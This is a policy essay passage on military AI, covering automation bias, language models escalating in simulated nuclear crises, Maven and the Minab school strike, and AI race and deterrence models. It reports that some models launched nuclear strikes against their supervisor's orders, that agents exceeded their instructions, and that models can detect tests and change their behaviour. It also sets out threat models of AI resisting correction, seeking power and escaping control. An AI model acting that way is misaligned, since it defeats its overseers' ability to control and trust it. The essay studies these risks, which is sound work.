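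These rates measure over-trust imperfectly, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer on good advice. The researchers also looked at whether people switched when they should. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, the accuracy of their switching rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. That is better evidence that training would help, although people who already know about AI may differ from others in ways that training would not reproduce. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. A professional would recognise aircraft better, but might stop checking the system after a long run of correct answers.

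Accidents suggest that soldiers, too, can trust automated systems too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automatic identification, and a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings, led to three deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof attributes this largely to the crew's trust in a display that labelled the plane a fighter, despite contradictory data. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Both explanations can be true, since people under pressure have less time to question a label.

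### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises commanders is harder to test than a classifier, because nobody can be certain what the right decision in a crisis would have been. Researchers have instead studied whether models tend to escalate and whether their advice is consistent. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones.

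Those models are long out of date, but the problem persisted in later ones. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models' behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew. The Cuban missile crisis ended without war because both governments made concessions.

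The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising. They asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

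The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model that picked at random would have chosen one 40 per cent of the time, and these figures alone do not show that the models were reckless.

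The inconsistency is more troubling for an army. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked once could easily get advice that the model would not repeat if asked again. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the variation. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be a reasonable judgement about a weak state with few other means of defence, or a stereotype from the training data, and the study cannot show which.

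Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive, though the game had no nuclear options. A new model can behave quite differently from its predecessor, so a government would need to repeat such tests for each model it meant to use. Hegseth's 30-day rule for fielding new models leaves little time for that.

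Bad information from an AI model can be as dangerous as a bad recommendation to attack. In September 2026 CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials discovered the mistake only after they had moved forces to make the ship submit to a search, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*. One of CNN's sources thought the incident could have started a war.

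### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence in one program. It suggests targets, ranks them and recommends weapons. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data streams now feed into it, and that its capacity was about 1,000 targets a day before Palantir added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Military Times reports that Claude helps to rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, whereas Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

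The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. He judged that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to act beyond its borders.

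By late November, however, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, which is close to Biddle's argument. Maven may have been excellent at producing targets, but the war's outcome depended on whether destroying them would make Iran give in.

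### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed about 120 children. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 to 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

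The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so what is known about the causes comes mostly from anonymous officials. Their accounts describe a series of failures:

- **The record was old.** The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
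- **Commanders ignored warnings.** CNN's sources said that senior commanders disregarded warnings about the proposed targets because they did not want to delay the target lists, as Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) recounts.
- **Planners had little time.** Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.
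- **Staff expected the software to catch mistakes.** Some personnel at Central Command relied on Maven to identify intelligence that was out of date or inconsistent.
- **No specialist looked.** Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut about 90 per cent of the staff at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the military's data or any gaps in its intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. It may be right about the software. But if some users believed Maven would spot old intelligence, they had misunderstood what it did, and the supplier is partly responsible for preventing such misunderstandings.

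Anthropic, which refuses to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, knew even less about the strike. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, by Manson and Chang, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He called the strike terrible but thought that the military had followed his company's principle that a human makes the final decision. If so, Minab shows how little that principle guarantees, because a person can make the final decision by approving a target from a record that is ten years out of date, without checking that it is still accurate.

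Earlier reports had put the blame on people. In March, officials thought the strike had probably resulted from a common human error rather than new technology, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former officials told Albergotti that the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI might have prevented the disaster by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. These accounts are compatible with the later ones. People made the original mistake, and other people then skipped the checks that might have caught it, partly because they trusted Maven to do them.

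No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own or that Claude processed the target. Nor does any show that a slower review would have caught the error, since human analysts had left the record uncorrected for years. A fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having done nothing for human rights. Any legal judgement will depend partly on whether commanders took feasible precautions, and the unpublished investigation probably contains the best evidence on that.

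### Human error, delay and learning from use

Defenders of military AI reply that it should be compared with what people do without it. In Afghanistan, American forces mistakenly killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in another strike in 2021. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

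The comparison with cars is incomplete, because a self-driving car does not usually lead its owner to travel five times as far. If an AI system lets an army strike five times as many targets a day, its error rate per target must fall by more than 80 per cent before the daily number of mistakes goes down. This test is right if speed leads commanders to add targets, but too strict if the army would have struck the same targets anyway over several months. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, worries that ambitious officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

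Waiting for a more reliable tool can also lead to deaths. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, cites a general who credits AI with cutting the time it takes to warn aircrews of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft can fly hundreds of kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warnings would often have been useless.

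A mistake in a warning does much less damage than a mistake in a target list. A false warning may make a pilot turn away from a missile battery that is not there, wasting fuel and perhaps abandoning the mission, while a false target can lead to a strike that destroys a school. An air force could therefore reasonably use a model for warnings well before trusting it with targets. Hegseth's 30-day rule does not distinguish between these uses.

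Generous and colleagues, researchers at Los Alamos, add that slow procurement is also dangerous. The United States began building the first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI speeds up science as much as they expect, a rival could find a way to defeat such a system before it enters service. This is a good argument for buying systems that engineers can change quickly, but a weaker one for skipping tests, because a quick change can introduce a fault as easily as remove one.

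Tools improve through use. After the Minab strike, Palantir updated Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. Palantir could probably have built it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries do not get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

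Lewis also thinks that checking the result of a decision matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. An army that does not investigate its strikes cannot tell whether a new tool is making them better or worse. In Minab, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment were complete within a week. But Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that months later military leaders had still not ordered the third, a standard intelligence review that would help explain what went wrong. Central Command had also cut its team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

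## Tools that could endanger the state that builds them

Advocates who compare AI to gunpowder or a better rifle assume that a weapon does what its owner wants. Weapons have harmed their owners before, as when anthrax escaped from the Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, but engineers could find and repair such faults. An AI that outperforms people at most tasks may be harder to fix, because it could notice attempts to correct it and work around them. The argument for using the best available tools would then fail, because the most capable tool might also be the hardest for its owner to control.

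### How a state could lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system when they want to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, who had earlier chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Alexandr Wang, describes several ways this could happen. Governments and companies might gradually hand over decisions to AI to keep up with faster competitors that rely on it, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy or the country's defences. One person might deliberately release a capable AI without safeguards. AI systems that do AI research might also improve their successors faster than people can check them.

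To show how fast automated research could be, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think a state that started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it. This is a judgement, since nobody can test the later stages without risking that loss of control.

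An AI system could resist correction without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for what it does, while its reasons remain largely unknown. Many aims can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a capable system could have reason to seek resources and copy itself to other computers. How likely this is remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human existence or that it poses none.

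Current models already show milder forms of the problem. By October 2026 OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exceeded their instructions. That month METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low. METR agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless methods of control improve too. Testing may not give enough warning, because advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

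A state could not rely on deterrence against an AI that had escaped its control. Generous and colleagues point out that such an AI might not weigh costs or change its behaviour to avoid punishment. It would have no cities to protect, and economic sanctions might have no effect on it.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

Rivalry could make loss of control more likely by giving each competitor a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

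Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and each extra win is worth *s* to it. But it also adds one point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of half a point. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams cut to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With *n* teams, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

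The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity raises the risk, and in these examples so do more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can take fewer precautions. The risk falls if capability matters more than cutting corners. With *µ* at 2, the figures in the top row become 0, 33 and 42 per cent.

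These percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, precautions also always slow a team down. This is only partly true, because customers and armies want reliable systems and some safety work makes an AI model more useful. But there is some evidence that competition has the predicted effect. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes it in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Companies had sometimes held back finished AI models for many months, but two years later they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He acknowledges that better testing methods explain part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each had a policy saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

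People who favour racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at all mental tasks.) Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if the developer won't stop when a model fails them. This reply is convincing about testing, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would produce enough safety research.

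### When racing pays

A state that accepts all this might still decide to race, if it fears a rival's lead enough. Suppose that a careful state faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster and, if there is no disaster, has a 50 per cent chance of leading in AI. Racing raises those figures to 20 and 70 per cent. The state values its own lead at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's lead at *r*.

- Care is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*r*), or 0.475 + 0.475*r*.
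- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*r*), or 0.56 + 0.24*r*.

Racing is therefore the better choice only if *r* is less than about 0.36. A government should race if it thinks a rival's lead would be nearly as bad as a disaster (*r* near 0), but not if it thinks a rival's lead would be half as good as its own (*r* = 0.5). The threshold changes greatly with the other quantities.

| Change to the example | Racing pays if a rival's lead is worth less than |
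|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Racing raises the risk of disaster only to 10% | 0.76 |
| Racing raises the risk of disaster to 35% | Slightly less than a disaster |
| Racing raises the chance of leading only to 60% | 0.03 |
| Racing raises the chance of leading to 90% | 0.62 |

Two people can therefore agree on the reasoning and recommend opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to compete hard and considers a rival's lead a very bad outcome. He argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. If he is right, coming second would be much worse for a democracy than an ordinary military disadvantage, because no later election or uprising could undo it.

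Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. That possibility makes a country's own lead less valuable than it seems, but a democracy's lead is still preferable to a dictatorship's unless democracies are as likely as dictatorships to misuse their power.

Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is a claim about these quantities, though he was writing about military AI in general. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials will accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control if they think the alternative is losing to a rival. In the example, a state that considers a rival's lead as bad as a disaster would accept a risk of up to 32 per cent. When scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a test might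 ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the rival does not respond. If the rival races too, each side's chance of leading returns to 50 per cent while the risk of disaster stays at 20 per cent or more, so both do worse than if both had been careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination.

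Even with those changes, racing never leaves a state worse off than restraint would, and it leaves the state better off if its rival races. The revised payoffs alone therefore don't make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, so their argument is strongest while the rival might still choose not to race.

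They doubt domination partly because AI models might be stolen. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while stopping a determined effort by a powerful state requires level five. If rivals can steal each new model, a leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate them. An army with today's best AI might easily defeat one with AI from many generations earlier, but have little advantage over one a single generation behind.

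### War over AI

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States faces three risks in a race: it could lose, it could provoke a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. The worked example covers losing the race and losing control, but not war. A state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage has the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

There are several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Either country seems unlikely to go to war over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An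 AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A war could also begin through miscalculation. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had disabled some of its forces. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might automate the decision to launch them, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

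### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

The fear of being dominated depends largely on whether AI could make nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways it might, such as finding submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers or running a missile defence that stops any retaliation. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks none of these is likely to work reliably.

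He starts from the premise that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. A country with much better drones and a far larger economy would still face the destruction of some of its cities if it tried to conquer a nuclear state.

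An attacker therefore has to destroy or block almost every weapon. Suppose a country has 100 weapons that could reach its enemy, and an AI-guided strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each weapon. It also could never rehearse the attack under real conditions.

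The calculation would change if one cyberattack could disable the whole arsenal, because the weapons would then fail together. Fearon answers that a country can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. It could also use decoys, or choose among plans by coin toss so that no AI could predict the choice without knowing the result. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's territory in advance. These measures make deterrence harder to defeat, but smuggled bombs would create new risks of theft and accidents.

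Fearon's argument also weakens the case for racing. If a nuclear state can still deter invasion after a rival takes the lead in AI, that lead is far less bad than a disaster, so *r* in the worked example is higher. He sees little reason for panic or very costly responses. The argument is less reassuring for states that have no nuclear weapons and doubt their allies' promises.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can yet imagine what it would do. They argue that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and that even an unjustified fear of a surprise attack could make governments quicker to use their weapons in a crisis. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, so his case against domination by a rival does not address the worry about loss of control. He expects AI to do more harm by helping terrorists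 and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states threaten to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance, to deter each other from pursuing one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have reason to stop a rival's project whether it expected the rival to keep control of the AI or lose it, since either could threaten its survival.

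Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference, such as corrupting a model's training data. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this form of deterrence already exists by default, because states can't protect large data centres well. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers might still get in.

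The worked example shows how the threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing. A state that values a rival's lead at 0.2 gets 0.57 from care and 0.608 from racing, so it races. Suppose sabotage would cut its chance of leading to 30 per cent and return the risk of disaster to 5 per cent. Racing would then yield only 0.418 if the state were sabotaged, so a chance of sabotage above 20 per cent would make care the better choice.

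By the same numbers, the threat is also dangerous. If the rival has the same values, it gets 0.352 by letting the other state race and 0.722 by sabotaging it successfully, so it would choose sabotage even with a 50 per cent chance of causing a war as bad as an AI disaster. The more a government fears its rival's lead, the more believable its threat is and the more risk it will take to carry it out.

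To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. States would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran a chatbot. To protect a project's secrets, AI inspectors might examine its code and report only whether it broke the rules. The standoff would be temporary and would give states time to agree on verification.

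Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that sabotage might gain time, but doubt it could do so for long. Better algorithms would weaken limits on chips and leave saboteurs fewer large data centres to target. If AI also made computer systems much harder to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. Deterrence depends on every important decision-maker believing the threat of sabotage, and a government that didn't take it seriously could start a war by ignoring it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether sabotage or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

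Revealing a secret method of sabotage, like revealing a zero day, helps the rival to block it. Missiles are easier to demonstrate, but a threat to fire them at a nuclear power over a computer project is harder to believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that threats of sabotage may be the default, but treats their likelihood, form and stability as very uncertain.

A proposal that Hatz attributes to Baum and colleagues uses deterrence for the opposite purpose. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. The threat would discourage preventive attacks but would also protect a project that was about to go out of control.

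### Whether faster progress could steady relations

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the collection with Brundage and Fearon that developing AI quickly might be safer than developing it slowly. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments don't know how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was very unsure of the other's capabilities and intentions. If AI advanced quickly and openly enough for governments to follow each other's progress, the period of uncertainty would be shorter.

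Kreps also expects advanced AI to help governments understand each other. A system could forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions might lead to fighting, before leaders committed themselves. Countries could keep their systems separate while agreeing on common methods for testing forecasts. Under her proposal, rivals could see such things as test results and the amount of computing power used in training, but countries wouldn't have to publish their code.

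Better forecasts would make governments less likely to misjudge each other's strength, but they could also make preventive war more tempting. If two rival governments correctly forecast that one of them will be far weaker within a year, that government has a clearer reason to attack now. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors that know each other's capabilities also take more risks than those that know nothing.

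Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, but a race tends to reward secrecy. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast, which leaves less time to build the shared arrangements she wants.

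Governments could share safety methods without revealing everything about their capabilities. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so even a state acting alone has reason to publish what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But in a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz reviews, investment in safety sometimes increases the total risk, because competitors respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

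## Whether makers must supply their tools, and on what terms

A state that wants a powerful AI model usually has to buy it from a private company, which may attach conditions or refuse to sell. Advocates of the best-tools argument think the company should do neither. They say that companies have a duty to the state that protects them, that elected governments should decide how to use force, and that troops cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse.

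### The case for a duty to supply

The claim that companies owe a debt is the weakest of these reasons if it rests on history, as it does for Karp and Zamiska. Many of today's AI engineers were born after the Cold War, or in other countries, and never benefited from the military contracts that built Silicon Valley. The claim is stronger if it rests on fairness. A company's offices and data centres are safe partly because other people serve in the armed forces, so the company should contribute something in return.

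Governments already collect contributions to national defence through taxes and, in emergencies, by compulsion. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other orders. A legislature can therefore turn a vague obligation into a legal duty with defined limits and payment. It is unsettled whether the Act could also force a company to change its product.

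The argument from democracy is more serious. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters cannot hold the company to account.

A refusal to sell is weaker than a veto, because the government can still carry out the operation with another tool. A refusal becomes more like a veto when nobody else can supply an adequate tool, or when the army has already come to rely on the company's tool. Thayer's argument is therefore stronger against withdrawing a tool during a war than against declining to sell it beforehand.

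Troops have the most practical reason to object to conditions on the tools they use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. No commander could accept that arrangement, because a missile warning may leave only minutes to respond. A limit that is known in advance and does not change during an operation is easier to accept, because an army can plan around it, as it does with a helicopter's maximum altitude.

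Buyers can reduce their dependence on a supplier without removing every condition it sets. On 27 November 2026 Poland agreed to buy Palantir's Maven system for about $300 million over five years, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The Polish defence minister said his forces would keep all the servers and data. He also said that Poland had no comparable product of its own and had chosen "the best system in the world". Poland will still need Palantir for updates, and may find it hard to stop using Maven when the contract ends.

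### Conscience, knowledge and gaps in the law

Many countries that conscript soldiers excuse conscientious objectors, and it would be strange to give an engineer less freedom than a conscript. A company's founders and staff have consciences, even if the company itself does not have one in the same sense, and some staff joined because the company had promised not to build certain things. Anthropic told the court in California that dropping its limits would contradict its founding purpose.

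A doctor who objects to a procedure can usually decline to perform it, but must not abandon a patient halfway through. By analogy, a company that refuses to supply its tools should do so early and openly, and help its customer move to another supplier.

A company may also know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. This is a strong reason to warn the buyer but a weaker reason to forbid a use. Armed forces accept risks with experimental aircraft after reading the test results, and they could do the same with AI models. But civilians near a target, unlike the pilot of an experimental aircraft, have not agreed to the risk. A company that expects its model to kill bystanders by mistake shares some responsibility if it sells the model for that use. Limits based on a model's unreliability should be temporary, since a later model may be reliable enough.

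The last reason for conditions is that a use can be legal only because legislators have not considered it. They often write laws assuming that some things are too slow or expensive to do on a large scale, and AI can make that assumption false. A company that accepts every lawful use then has to help with things that legislators never chose to allow. This reason does not apply if they considered a ban and decided against it.

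### If we don't, somebody else will

Companies often hear that refusing is pointless because a competitor will do the work. The standard example is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which used its software to recognise objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April 2018, and some later resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract end. It then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity.

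Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit of its main Maven contract with Palantir, which succeeded Google on the project, to about $1.3 billion. Eight years after the protest, Maven helped American forces find targets in Iran. The withdrawal changed who built Maven and may have delayed it, though no public evidence shows by how much. If Google's engineers had stayed, they might have insisted on more safeguards, but the Pentagon might have ignored them.

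In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance, which it had made less than seven years earlier. Nobody outside the company had a say in the decision. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI.

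Even so, the claim that somebody else will do the work depends partly on how many companies believe it. Suppose three companies can make a tool, and the state goes without it only if all three refuse. If each of the other two has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is only a 1 per cent chance that one company's refusal will keep the tool from the state. If each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the figure rises to 25 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it rises to 81 per cent. As in a stag hunt between states, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A joint refusal would not necessarily be good, since it could keep a useful defence from a country that needs one.

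Advocates cannot fully rely on both the claim that a competitor will supply the tool anyway and the claim that a refusal endangers troops. A refusal endangers troops only if no competitor can immediately supply an equally good tool, and in that case the refusal makes a difference. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders in February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told them he had many other suppliers. Both statements can be true if Claude was somewhat better than its rivals, but the greater its advantage, the more Anthropic's refusal mattered.

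Within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Replacing Claude took much longer. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove it, and used Anthropic's models in the war on Iran after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed.

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned in 1973 whether such calculations settle what a person should do. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do it faster. Someone who cared only about consequences would tell him to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions and the commitments he has built his life around. If Williams is right, an engineer may refuse even when refusing changes nothing,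 but cannot then claim to have prevented the harm.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance while those exclusions were in force.

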